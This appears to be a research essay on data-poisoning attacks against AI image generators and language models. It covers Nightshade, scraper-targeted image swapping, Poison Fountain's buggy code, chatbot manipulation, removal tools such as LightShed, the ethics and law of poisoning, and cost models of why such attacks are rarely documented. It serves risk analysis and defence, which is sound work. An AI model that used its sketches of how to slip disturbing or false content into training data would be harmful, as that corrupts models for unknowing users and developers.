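Nightshade can put pressure on a company by making its model produce ordinary pictures of the wrong thing, since someone who asks for a dog and gets a cat can't use the picture. Gore would upset the user more, but the picture would be no more useless. Zhao's example is a motorcycle that the model takes for a coffee mug.

Making an image generator produce disturbing pictures could also hurt the people who poisoned it. If Disney poisoned its Cinderella pictures to produce gore, children who asked for Cinderella would see gory images of Disney's own character. An illustrator whose name people use as a prompt would have the same problem. Artists also want AI companies to become their customers, and they need sympathy from the public and lawmakers, much of which they would lose if their protest caused a child to get a violent picture.

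Artists usually also use their websites to attract customers. Nightshade suits this because the poisoned picture still looks like the artist's work. Posting gore captioned "dog" would put off customers long before any company trained a model on it.

### Sending scrapers a different picture

A site owner could avoid putting off customers by showing the disturbing picture only to scrapers. Kudurru, a tool that the company Spawning introduced in 2023, did something similar with a harmless picture. WinBuzzer's *Kudurru Novel Tool Blocks AI Web Scraping of Images* (2023) explains that when Kudurru detected a scraper on one website, it blocked the scraper's internet address on every other site in the network. Site owners could also "poison" the scraper by sending it a different picture from the one it requested. WinBuzzer's example is a picture with the words "NO AI", which a model might come to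 associate with the style or subject it was supposed to learn.

That is a mild protest, but an angry owner could do worse with a tool that accepted any replacement picture, and ordinary visitors would still see the real artwork. The owner would also control the captions, unlike someone who buys lapsed web addresses from an old list. Of the tools that activists have used, this kind comes closest to letting an outsider pair a harmless caption with a disturbing picture.

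The attack would still be crude. The mismatch between picture and caption would often reveal it, and if every request returned the same picture, the developer could remove the duplicates.

The tool could also mistake a person for a scraper, since many people may share one internet address. A student at a university where someone else runs a scraper might open an illustrator's page and see gore, presented under the illustrator's own name. Most professional artists would probably not take that risk when "NO AI" makes their point.

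### Poison Fountain

The people behind Poison Fountain, a project launched in early January 2026, write on its website that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). They say they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. Website owners can hide the project's links to poisoned data in their pages for scrapers to find. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and the organizers hope language models will learn from it.

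Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that five people are involved, some of them at major companies. This information comes from an anonymous source who spoke to the technology news site The Register, and outsiders can't easily check it. Red Hot Cyber also says the organizers want to draw attention to the weaknesses of AI models, which is a milder aim than the one on their website. The organizers may have both aims.

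The project's effect is even less certain. Landymore wrote in its first weeks that it was unclear how many website owners would join and whether AI companies could easily filter out the bad code. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that research on small amounts of poison inspired the organizers. But Souly and colleagues' 250 documents worked only with an unusual trigger phrase, so their result does not show that a few buggy programs would make a model write bad code in general.

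Poison Fountain shows that some activists want to cause damage for its own sake. They might have fewer objections to disturbing content than artists who hope for licence fees. Yet the activists chose faulty code, probably because it looks much like good code and is hard to filter out. A violent picture is much easier to detect, and it would not make a chatbot less reliable.

### The calls to "poison AI"

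By August 2026, journalists were describing a wider movement. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to feed future models so much false or corrupted material that the models become useless. Some want to flood the internet with misleading AI-generated content, and others discuss uploading false information. TechRadar includes artists who use Nightshade in the movement, although their aims are narrower.

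A Reddit group about poisoning AI had gained 46,000 followers since it started in January, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). But following a group takes one click, and many followers may only read the jokes.

The group's best-known success was an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo that falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June 2026. One post claimed he had caught it from his vice president, whose bite would supposedly give him superpowers. The summary later disappeared. Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against the group because it was "clearly satire".

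Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of hot-dog-eating technology reporters, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. That is far too soon for several companies to have trained new models, so the chatbots must have looked the page up. This was probably not data poisoning, which requires a model to be trained on the false material. A text-to-image model that relies only on its training can't be fooled by a newly published page, so activists would have to wait for the next round of training and hope that the company used their pictures.

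The movement has attracted attention mainly with jokes. People share a story about a rabid president because it is funny and makes the AI company look foolish. Gore would spoil the joke, and Reddit could hardly excuse it as satire. But a loose group of this size can't control every angry member. NullBulge, which also claimed to be defending artists, attacked users of AI art tools with malware, although money was probably part of the motive.

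### Removing the poison

AI companies may already be able to remove Nightshade's changes from pictures. In 2025 Hanna Foerster of the University of Cambridge and colleagues in Germany and Texas presented LightShed, a program that detects and removes them. It detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy in tests, according to LightShed's own website.

LightShed is possible because anyone can download Nightshade, so researchers can run ordinary pictures through it and train a program on the versions before and after. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that, given a new picture, the program first reconstructs the pattern that the protection tool may have added. If a measure of the information in that pattern is above a set level, the program marks the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern. This works because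 the added patterns are more regular than the pictures.

If LightShed caught 99.98% of poisoned pictures in real use, only 200 in a million would get through, probably too few to matter unless many concerned the same word. But the figure comes from a laboratory, and Nightshade's makers could change their program in response. They warned in 2024 that companies would find ways around it. Foerster and her colleagues say they want to encourage better protection for artists, and they share their code only for research. Their results don't show that any company uses LightShed, though a company with enough money could build something similar.

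*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) suggests that companies may not need a special program to defeat these protections. Its method uses ordinary models that turn one picture into another, such as FLUX, and does not need matched pairs of clean and protected pictures for training. A new version of Nightshade might therefore give artists less extra protection than they expect. However, the paper discusses LightShed as a way around tools that protect an artist's style, so its findings may apply more to Glaze than to Nightshade.

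Removing the poison does more harm to the plan behind Nightshade than detecting it does. HubSpot's *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon* argued that it would be cheaper for developers to avoid poisoned pictures than to clean them, so the poison would act as a "do not scrape" flag. If cleaning becomes cheap, a company can ignore the flag and train on the picture anyway, probably paying much less for the cleaning than for a licence.

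### Has it affected any commercial model?

Shan and colleagues damaged models in the laboratory, but that does not prove that artists have damaged a commercial one. The accounts of Nightshade discussed here include no report of damage to a named company's model. Zhao told VentureBeat in January 2024 that he had not heard from the companies behind the leading image generators and did not expect to. Their silence proves little, because a company with a damaged model would have good reason to hide it, and one that had filtered out the poison would not want to explain how.

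When Nightshade came out, some companies were already training image generators only on pictures they had the right to use. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison* names Google, Adobe, Shutterstock and Getty Images, which promised to cover their customers' legal costs when they were sure their generators had been trained this way. These companies were doing what Nightshade's makers want, but their reason was copyright law. It can hardly have been Nightshade, since the article appeared within a week of the tool's release.

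Robbie Ford, who studies media at Monash University in Australia, told AdNews he thinks companies will keep scraping Reddit despite some poison because their models also learn vocabulary, grammar and jargon from it. If image companies reason the same way, they may keep collecting pictures without permission even if their models generate the wrong images for a few words.

### Self-defence or sabotage

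Supporters of Nightshade can argue that artists are free to alter their own work, and that doing so harms only companies that take it without asking. Even the Australian Federal Police urge people to consider poisoning pictures of themselves to make it harder for criminals to create fakes. The police and Monash University developed a tool for this called Silverer.

Silverer is easier to defend than Nightshade because it is meant to protect the person who uses it from criminals. Shan and colleagues say that Nightshade tries to change a model's behaviour "for *all* users". Most of those users have never copied an artist's work, although an artist might reply that these users benefit from the copying. DailyAI reports that some critics compare Nightshade to a cyberattack.

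Claire Tanner and colleagues at Monash University defend data poisoning as a possible form of civil disobedience in an article for The Conversation (2026). SoylentNews' *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form* reproduces some of their comparisons, including Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat, which led to a boycott, and hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. Gadget Review's *People Are Quietly Sabotaging AI Models From the Inside* reports that they also draw on the philosopher John Rawls to argue that poisoning can be ethical when it protects rights that everyone would want to defend.

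The bus boycott is a poor comparison for data poisoning, because the passengers put pressure on the company by refusing to ride. Poisoning is more like workers salting hotel guests' coffee, since the guests had done nothing to the workers and most users of an image generator have done nothing to artists. People may accept such harm when it is small, as when a user asks for a dog and gets a cat. Tanner and colleagues also recognize that sabotage could hurt people who rely too heavily on AI.

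Poison may also hurt organizations that the activists didn't mean to target. TechRadar's main concern is specialized systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often have less training data and fewer security checks than large AI companies' models. For similar reasons, a small company that fine-tunes an image model may suffer more from Nightshade than the large companies that made artists angry.

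Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, finds it hard to regard tricking AI systems as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. He accepts that people can often manipulate these systems, and mentions that Google's AI summaries once described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath who wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. His objection is stronger against jokes like this one than against Nightshade, whose makers at least have a plan for getting artists paid.

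The law is unsettled. In an article republished by Stuff as *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026), Tanner and colleagues write that people who poison data might face criminal penalties under American or British computer misuse laws and would probably break AI companies' terms of service. They add that the EU's AI Act requires measures to prevent and detect poisoning, but that these duties usually fall on developers. The position of individuals who poison data is less clear.

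An artist who posts an altered picture on their own website has not broken into anyone's computer, since the company used a scraper to collect it. A prosecutor would probably have to show that the artist meant to interfere with the company's system. Nightshade's makers say they do not want to break models, which might help an artist in court. Poison Fountain's organizers have written that they want to inflict damage, which would probably make a case against them easier.

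### If the pictures were disturbing

Disturbing content would make poisoning much harder to justify as self-defence, which normally excuses no more harm than the defender needs to cause. Making a generator produce a cat when the user asks for a dog already spoils the result, so gore would harm the user more without giving the artist any more protection. Tanner and colleagues define poisoning as adding misleading, biased or nonsensical content, so their defence of it does not obviously extend to pictures that hurt people who see them.

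Using disturbing images would probably weaken a legal defence too. A court might believe that an artist used Nightshade to protect their work, but it would be less likely to believe that about someone who had linked "birthday cake" to a picture of a corpse. Some pictures are also illegal to distribute, whatever the reason.

An activist might answer that companies can ignore a generator that sometimes draws a cat by mistake but not a scandal over violent pictures, so a short, shocking campaign would do less harm overall than years of ineffective protest. But for the campaign to work, the company would have to know why it was under attack, and it would be more likely to improve its filters and call the police than to start paying artists. If the filters then blocked the gory pictures, users would get no picture. The activist would have taken a much greater legal risk to achieve roughly what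 Nightshade tries to achieve with pictures of cats.

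## Why documented cases are scarce and what the scarcity shows

As of October 2026, there was no known confirmed case of someone poisoning an image generator to make it produce disturbing content. This may be because most possible attackers have easier ways to get what they want. Activists, for example, can damage an image generator without exposing anyone to gore. But some attacks may have failed, been mistaken for glitches or been kept secret by a company, and each of these possibilities would have different implications for a risk assessment.

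### What the incident databases hold

Several organizations collect reports of harm involving AI. The AI Incident Database lists Tay and the NullBulge malware, but neither involved an altered image generator. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs its own monitor. One entry, *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, describes a covert trade in which people put false data and hidden behaviour into large AI models. It mentions language models and generative AI in general but names no image generator. The entry is very weak evidence because an AI system wrote its summary and the OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

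The OECD's monitor classifies news articles, so an attack that no journalist noticed will not appear in it. The lack of known cases is also not based on a complete search of the AI Incident Database or MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and either could contain a little-known case. But a poisoned image generator that shocked many users would probably have made the news.

### The INSS memorandum

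Hershkovitz's memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), dated April 2026 and posted in July, gives the impression that poisoning is already common. He calls it "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and lists eight kinds of attacker in a table: governments, their proxies, insiders, competitors, criminals, people in the supply chain, activists who hack, and people with few resources.

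Some of the motives in the table could lead to disturbing pictures, such as an insider's grievance, a competitor's wish to hurt a rival's reputation, or an activist's wish to send a message. But the table does not mention people who want to shock strangers for fun, harass a religious community or frighten children. "Curiosity" and "opportunism", which Hershkovitz lists for people with few resources, might cover some pranks. The table also gives no numbers, so we can't tell from it how many people have tried to poison a model.

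He gives less evidence of actual attacks than his wording suggests. He writes that several recent incidents on public model-sharing sites led back to contractors and companies working with governments. The works he cites for this include *BadNets*, a 2017 academic paper about hidden behaviour in models, which is too old to document a recent incident. He also says that criminal groups sell "data poisoning-as-a-service", citing academic papers, a company blog and web articles, but no police case or court record.

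Hershkovitz then presents four "real-world" cases, two of which are research. His introduction attributes the attacks on Wikipedia and LAION to "technically sophisticated adversaries", though he also explains that researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich demonstrated them. The warfarin study was an experiment in which researchers tampered with the research dataset behind a model that predicts doses of the drug. The predicted dose changed by an average of about 93% for 75% of patients.

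The table below checks his cases against the three conditions for a documented case.

| Case | Intent | Change to a model | Output reaching real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Users wanted to corrupt it | Uncertain how much of the abuse it had learned | Yes |
| Wikipedia and LAION | Researchers wanted to test a weakness | Only in the researchers' own experiments | No |
| Pravda network | Probably propaganda aimed at language models | Some signs, but no proof | Chatbots passed on its claims, perhaps after looking them up |
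| Warfarin | Researchers wanted to test a weakness | Only in an experiment | No |

Tay comes closest to meeting the standard, and it produced text.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) also says that people already poison AI systems. Its examples are Tay, similar cases involving Chinese and Korean chatbots, a search engine's autocomplete feature and Google's image search. None of these is an image generator, but that is weak evidence that people don't poison image generators, because the paper was written when text-to-image models were only beginning to reach a wide public.

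### Suspected cases

A claim from June 2026 shows how a suspicion can come to look like a finding. PulseAugur's *Poisoned Training Data Suspected in Generative AI Output* states that "researchers are observing potential instances" of poisoned training data. An AI system wrote that sentence from two posts on the social network Mastodon. Both posts repeat the same headline and apparently share the same blog post, so the "researchers" may be a single blogger. The headline mentions only "possible signs" of poisoning. One post is tagged "art", so the claim is probably about pictures. It is unproven, because nothing in the posts identifies an attacker, any planted pictures or a model that changed.

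Matsumoto describes another suspected case in *how spamming stylized images can poison the (gen AI) well*. A few YouTube users have reportedly noticed models producing faces with unrequested distortions that look like picture filters. Matsumoto links this to large numbers of stylized pictures in the training data, and accepts that users might have caused it collectively without meaning to. If so, there was no attacker, and the evidence is weak anyway because it comes from a few users and image models distort faces for many other reasons.

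### Where people do manipulate AI

People manipulate chatbots much more readily, largely because they can see the result immediately. According to the account Schneier quotes, the journalist with the made-up hot-dog ranking spent only 20 minutes on his article. Google's AI and ChatGPT presented the ranking as true, but Anthropic's Claude did not. When some answers noted that the article might be a joke, he added the words "this is not satire", and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it as more credible.

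That second attempt would be very hard with an image generator's training data. The journalist could ask the chatbot a question, see what had gone wrong and change his page the same afternoon. Someone who posts poisoned pictures has to wait for the next model, and if it draws normal cats, they won't know whether the developer never collected the pictures, filtered them out or collected too few.

The Russian-linked Pravda network is a more serious case. Hershkovitz counts more than 1,900 links to its websites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, about half of them in the Russian edition. He says the network "successfully poisons AI training data", but a chatbot can also repeat propaganda from a page it has just looked up. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides better evidence that the material could get into training. The lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington,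 found the network's content in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use to train models, and reports further signs that language models had absorbed some of it. The lab believes the network almost certainly intends to influence the output of language models.

A government can wait for results, which a troll or a small competitor usually can't. Its propaganda also reaches readers in the meantime, so it is useful even if no model ever trains on it. A gory picture captioned "cat" has little use apart from the attack.

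The closest parallel involving pictures is the attack on Google's image search. Cinà and colleagues report that extremists labelled pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers", an allusion to the Holocaust. Their aim was much like that of the hypothetical attack in which someone who asks for a kippah gets an antisemitic caricature. The Google case shows that some hate groups will try to attach an insult to the words a community uses, so a lack of malice can't explain why nobody is known to have done this to an image generator. But a search engine displays existing pictures, so the extremists only had to post and label theirs, and they could check the search results themselves. It is also unclear whether they changed anything Google's software had learned or merely supplied pictures that matched the words.

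An image generator that searched the web for reference pictures before drawing would share some of this weakness. An attacker could then get a result without waiting for anyone to train a new model.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

Security researchers have long asked why criminals leave so many easy targets alone. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley argue that a large-scale attack has to be profitable on average, not just in favourable cases. A dog's name may occasionally help an attacker get into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

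Laboratory attacks on image generators take place under favourable conditions. The researchers choose the model, the words and the pictures, and they know that the training will take place. An attacker outside the laboratory also spends effort on attempts that fail because the developer collects none of the poisoned pictures or nobody downloads the poisoned model.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that take about the same effort however many people they reach from those that take effort for each victim. The second kind reaches far fewer people, so the attacker needs victims who are worth much more than average and easy to recognize. Poisoning a leading image service would be the first kind, since reaching more users would take no extra work, but outsiders can rarely do it. Attackers who settle for small services or hobbyists' models have to repeat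 much of the work for each one, and they often can't see who uses it.

The argument is about people who want money. A bored troll may not mind wasting a weekend.

*When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020) provides some direct evidence that attackers can neglect a weakness for years. It studied the computers that control factories and buildings. About 100,000 were directly reachable over the internet, many with no password or encryption, and researchers had warned that malicious people "might already be doing this". Dodson and colleagues followed over 10,000 of the devices for four years and found that fewer than 25% ever received a software update. They also set up 120 decoy devices and searched 70 million posts on underground forums, and concluded that cybercriminals had little skill or interest in attacking such equipment.

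A similar study could test whether few people try to poison image generators. Researchers could search criminal forums and message boards for people discussing, selling or asking for poisoned image models. Finding almost nothing among millions of posts would be much better evidence than the lack of news stories, although the search would miss an attacker who told nobody. Carlini and colleagues made a small start when they looked for malicious pictures at lapsed web addresses and found none.

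Most known software flaws also go unused. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that attackers have been seen exploiting about 6% of published flaws. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks such attacks, confirmed exploitation of just 1% in 2025. The figures differ partly because Cyentia's covers all years. Old flaws can remain useful to attackers, and 38% of the exploitation attempts Cyentia recorded were against flaws published more than ten years earlier.

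If there were ten published ways to poison an image generator, and each had a 6% chance of ever being used, there would be a 54% chance that nobody had used any of them. The number ten is invented, and the comparison with software flaws is weakened because security companies constantly watch networks for known attacks but do not watch for disturbing pictures in the same way. But many software flaws give an attacker access to money or data. If criminals ignore most of those, it would be unsurprising if they also ignored a method that gives them neither.

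Attackers also tend to choose simple methods against AI. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, contrast the elaborate attacks in research papers with the simple tactics used in practice. (A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most affect a model's output.) The material published with their paper includes 100 "evasive" phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, and an analysis of an anti-phishing contest. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past software that watches networks for intruders, but it does not report a new search for such evidence.

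The many people who have downloaded Nightshade are a partial exception, because it does the difficult calculations for them.

### The attacker's calculation

A sensible attacker would multiply together the chances of getting through each step of the attack chain, multiply the result by what success is worth, and subtract the cost:

expected result = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆) × gain − cost

Each p is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The attacker bears the cost whether or not the attack works, and that cost should include the risk of punishment. A positive result is not enough reason to go ahead, because another method may give a better one.

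An outsider who wants to embarrass a large image service by poisoning its model needs six things to happen, each given an invented probability here. The developer must collect enough of the poisoned pictures (50%), the pictures must survive filtering (30%), the model must learn the link between the prompt and the disturbing content (30%), the output must pass the filter (40%), someone must type the prompt and see the result (90%), and a scandal must follow (50%). The chance that all six happen is 0.81%, or about 1 in 123.

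| Invented figures | Poisoning the training data | Prompting the service and telling a reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.81% | 50% |
| Gain from success | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost | $2,000 | $100 |
| Expected result | −$1,595 | +$9,900 |

The scandal is worth more in the first column because the company can't blame a user who asked for something harmless. Even so, poisoning loses money on average. It would do as well as prompting, on average, only if the scandal were worth about $1.5 million to the attacker.

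Real attackers do not work with such precise numbers. Allodi (2018), who infiltrated a leading Russian cybercrime market to study it, notes that the factors behind attackers' economic decisions remain unclear and that nobody has quantified them. For someone with a grudge, the gain may be mostly satisfaction, which is hard to quantify. People may also overestimate their chances after reading that twenty pictures can corrupt a model. The calculation is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting what a particular person will do.

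The same formula applies to other attackers. An insider at a small company would have higher probabilities at most steps, but also more to lose. For someone who uploads an altered model, the first probability would be the chance that anyone uses it.

### Attempts that fail

Some people may be trying to poison image generators and failing. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about who can reach their data and models. It found that research papers on poisoning assume attackers can alter an impractically large share of the training data. In one example it gives, outsiders can reach 1% of a company's data, which is less than most published attacks need. Still, the basic conditions for each of the six kinds of attack it studied existed in at least some companies.

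This criticism applies only partly to image generators. Many companies in such a survey train models on their own records, which a stranger can't alter, whereas developers of image generators often collect pictures that anyone can post. Nightshade also needed to poison only about 2% of the related pictures. Grosse and colleagues' point fits a small service better if it fine-tunes a model on pictures it has bought or made, since an outsider would have no way to add poisoned ones.

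Attacks also tend to work less well on live services than in papers. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* examines attempts to trick image-recognition software without knowing how it works. Earlier studies had reported success rates above 95%, but the attacks were less effective against commercial cloud services, which the paper attributes to several common mistakes in the earlier research. This supports only the general point that a laboratory success rate may be too optimistic, because the attacks do not involve poisoning or image generation.

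Failed poisoning should leave traces. A developer's filter might repeatedly reject copies of the same hateful picture, captioned as cats and drawn from a small group of websites. A model-sharing site might remove altered models that hardly anyone had downloaded. If companies published records of these rejections and removals, and there were many, that would suggest documented cases are scarce because attempts fail rather than because few people try. Independent researchers could look for similar patterns in public image collections, where the pictures may remain even if no model learned from them.

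Failure and lack of interest are difficult to separate completely, because people who expect to fail often don't try.

### Successes that look like errors

A successful attack could go unrecognized if people took the picture for one of the occasional bad results that sound models return.

As with the Pippi Longstocking pictures, even a strange result that repeats can have an innocent explanation. In *Dreaming in Watermarks*, Toback (2026) describes giving ChatGPT and Gemini the same prompt and getting the same picture with the same faint watermark from both. Jessica Nash, a software scientist at Duke University, attributes this to LAION, training data that the two systems share. The match alone doesn't show which collection was responsible, but a common source is a more natural explanation than an attacker poisoning two rival companies' models to make them draw a watermark.

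The people who build models may also be slow to think of an attack. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a cybersecurity background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning. They found no such link for a background in machine learning. With so few respondents, the pattern could easily be chance.

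Hershkovitz argues that many of the best detection programs perform little better than guessing when the share of poisoned data is realistic. His source is a paper about AI systems that write code. For image generators, his argument is more worrying when the attacker uses an obscure hateful symbol or a rare prompt than when the image shows gore, which any user would notice.

Anyone can test this explanation on open-weight models by giving thousands of ordinary prompts to the most popular ones and looking for a prompt that keeps returning the same unrelated disturbing subject. They could then run that prompt on the model's original version to see whether somebody had altered the model. Finding even a few deliberate alterations would suggest that other attacks had passed for errors. With closed models, outsiders would mostly have to rely on users' complaints, because the company holds the earlier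 versions and the training data.

### Victims who say nothing

A company that found that its model had been poisoned would have good reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment and the fear of encouraging other attackers. But if users saw shocking pictures, somebody would probably post them, and the public would learn that the model was faulty even if the company kept the attack secret.

A company can hide an attack completely if its staff find the problem before release. No affected picture would then have reached a user, so the attack would not count as a documented case even if the company disclosed it. Unreported attacks are therefore likely to include more near misses than successes. Attacks could also go unreported on small services whose few users complained privately, or on a children's app whose users told nobody.

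Anonymous surveys can help find unreported attacks. Grosse and colleagues promised participants anonymity and asked whether they had encountered an attack on an AI system and what it involved. They also note that an earlier survey found cases of poisoning in the wild, so some companies may have experienced poisoning that the public never heard about. This is the best evidence that victims stay silent, but it does not show that any case involved an image generator, and participants may have mistaken bad data for an attack. A survey of companies that run image generators would be more useful if it asked for the evidence behind each suspicion.

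Court records and former employees can also reveal incidents that a company keeps quiet, as they might have in the ByteDance intern's case if the company had not announced it. If there were a lawsuit over a poisoned image model, or if several former employees independently described hidden incidents, company silence would be a much more convincing explanation for the scarcity of documented cases.

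### How little silence proves

If each successful attack independently has a chance p of becoming public, the chance that n such attacks all stay hidden is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, again an invented figure, 20 attacks would all stay hidden 36% of the time, and 100 attacks only 0.6% of the time.

| Chance that an attack becomes public | No record after 20 attacks | No record after 100 attacks | Attacks needed before silence is less than 5% likely |
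|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 50% | 0.0001% | Practically zero | 5 |

If someone initially thought that no attacks and 20 attacks were equally likely, hearing of none would raise the chance they give to no attacks from 50% to about 74%, assuming the 5% figure. That still leaves about a one-in-four chance of 20 attacks. If the alternative were 100 attacks, hearing of none would almost rule it out.

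What the scarcity shows depends heavily on the kind of attack. A popular model that drew gore for "cat" might easily have a 50% chance of becoming news, so even five such pranks would probably have produced a public record. A model that returned an obscure hateful symbol for a rare prompt might have a chance of 1% or less, so dozens of those attacks could have happened without becoming public.

The attacks would not be independent. If journalists uncovered one, people would begin to check other strange pictures and might find several older cases at once, so the first discovery is likely to be harder than the second. People may also publicize an odd picture without proof that anyone intended it, so a fully documented case is less likely than publicity. The arithmetic covers only attacks that worked, and thousands of people could have posted poisoned pictures that no developer ever used.

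### What could end the rarity

A lack of past attacks doesn't reliably predict a lack of future ones, because one new tool can change what unskilled attackers can do. Dodson and colleagues point to Mirai, malware that took over routers and webcams and infected an estimated 600,000 devices at its peak in 2016. After its source code became public on a hacking forum, people who could not have written it used it to build their own networks of hijacked devices. In another case, a group published a method, allegedly developed by the US National Security Agency, for breaking into Windows computers. Criminals used it in the WannaCry malware, which infected hundreds of thousands of machines in May 2017.

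A free program for poisoning image generators with disturbing content could have a similar effect on the attack chain. In the invented example, suppose the tool raised the chance of collection to 90%, of surviving the filter to 80% and of successful learning to 90%. The overall chance of success would rise from 0.81% to about 12%, and the expected result would go from a loss of $1,595 to a gain of $3,832. Prompting would still pay more, at $9,900. But if better safeguards cut the chance of getting a scandalous picture by prompting from 50% to 5%, prompting would bring only $900, less than poisoning. A company that made its service harder to abuse with prompts could therefore give determined attackers more reason to consider poisoning its training data.

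New tools do not always bring a wave of attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts roughly 200 software flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, even though people now publish far more flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers have exploited few of the flaws found with AI, despite warnings that such tools would lead to mass attacks. These figures are recent and may rise as attackers catch up. The magazine also reports that attackers seem to exploit flaws faster than ever once they choose to.

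Poisoning could also become more rewarding. If developers updated their models every week, attackers would see results sooner, and after a first successful extortion, other criminals would know that companies pay. Either change would probably be visible before there were many victims. So would a poisoning program made for disturbing pictures, or an offer of altered image models on a criminal forum.
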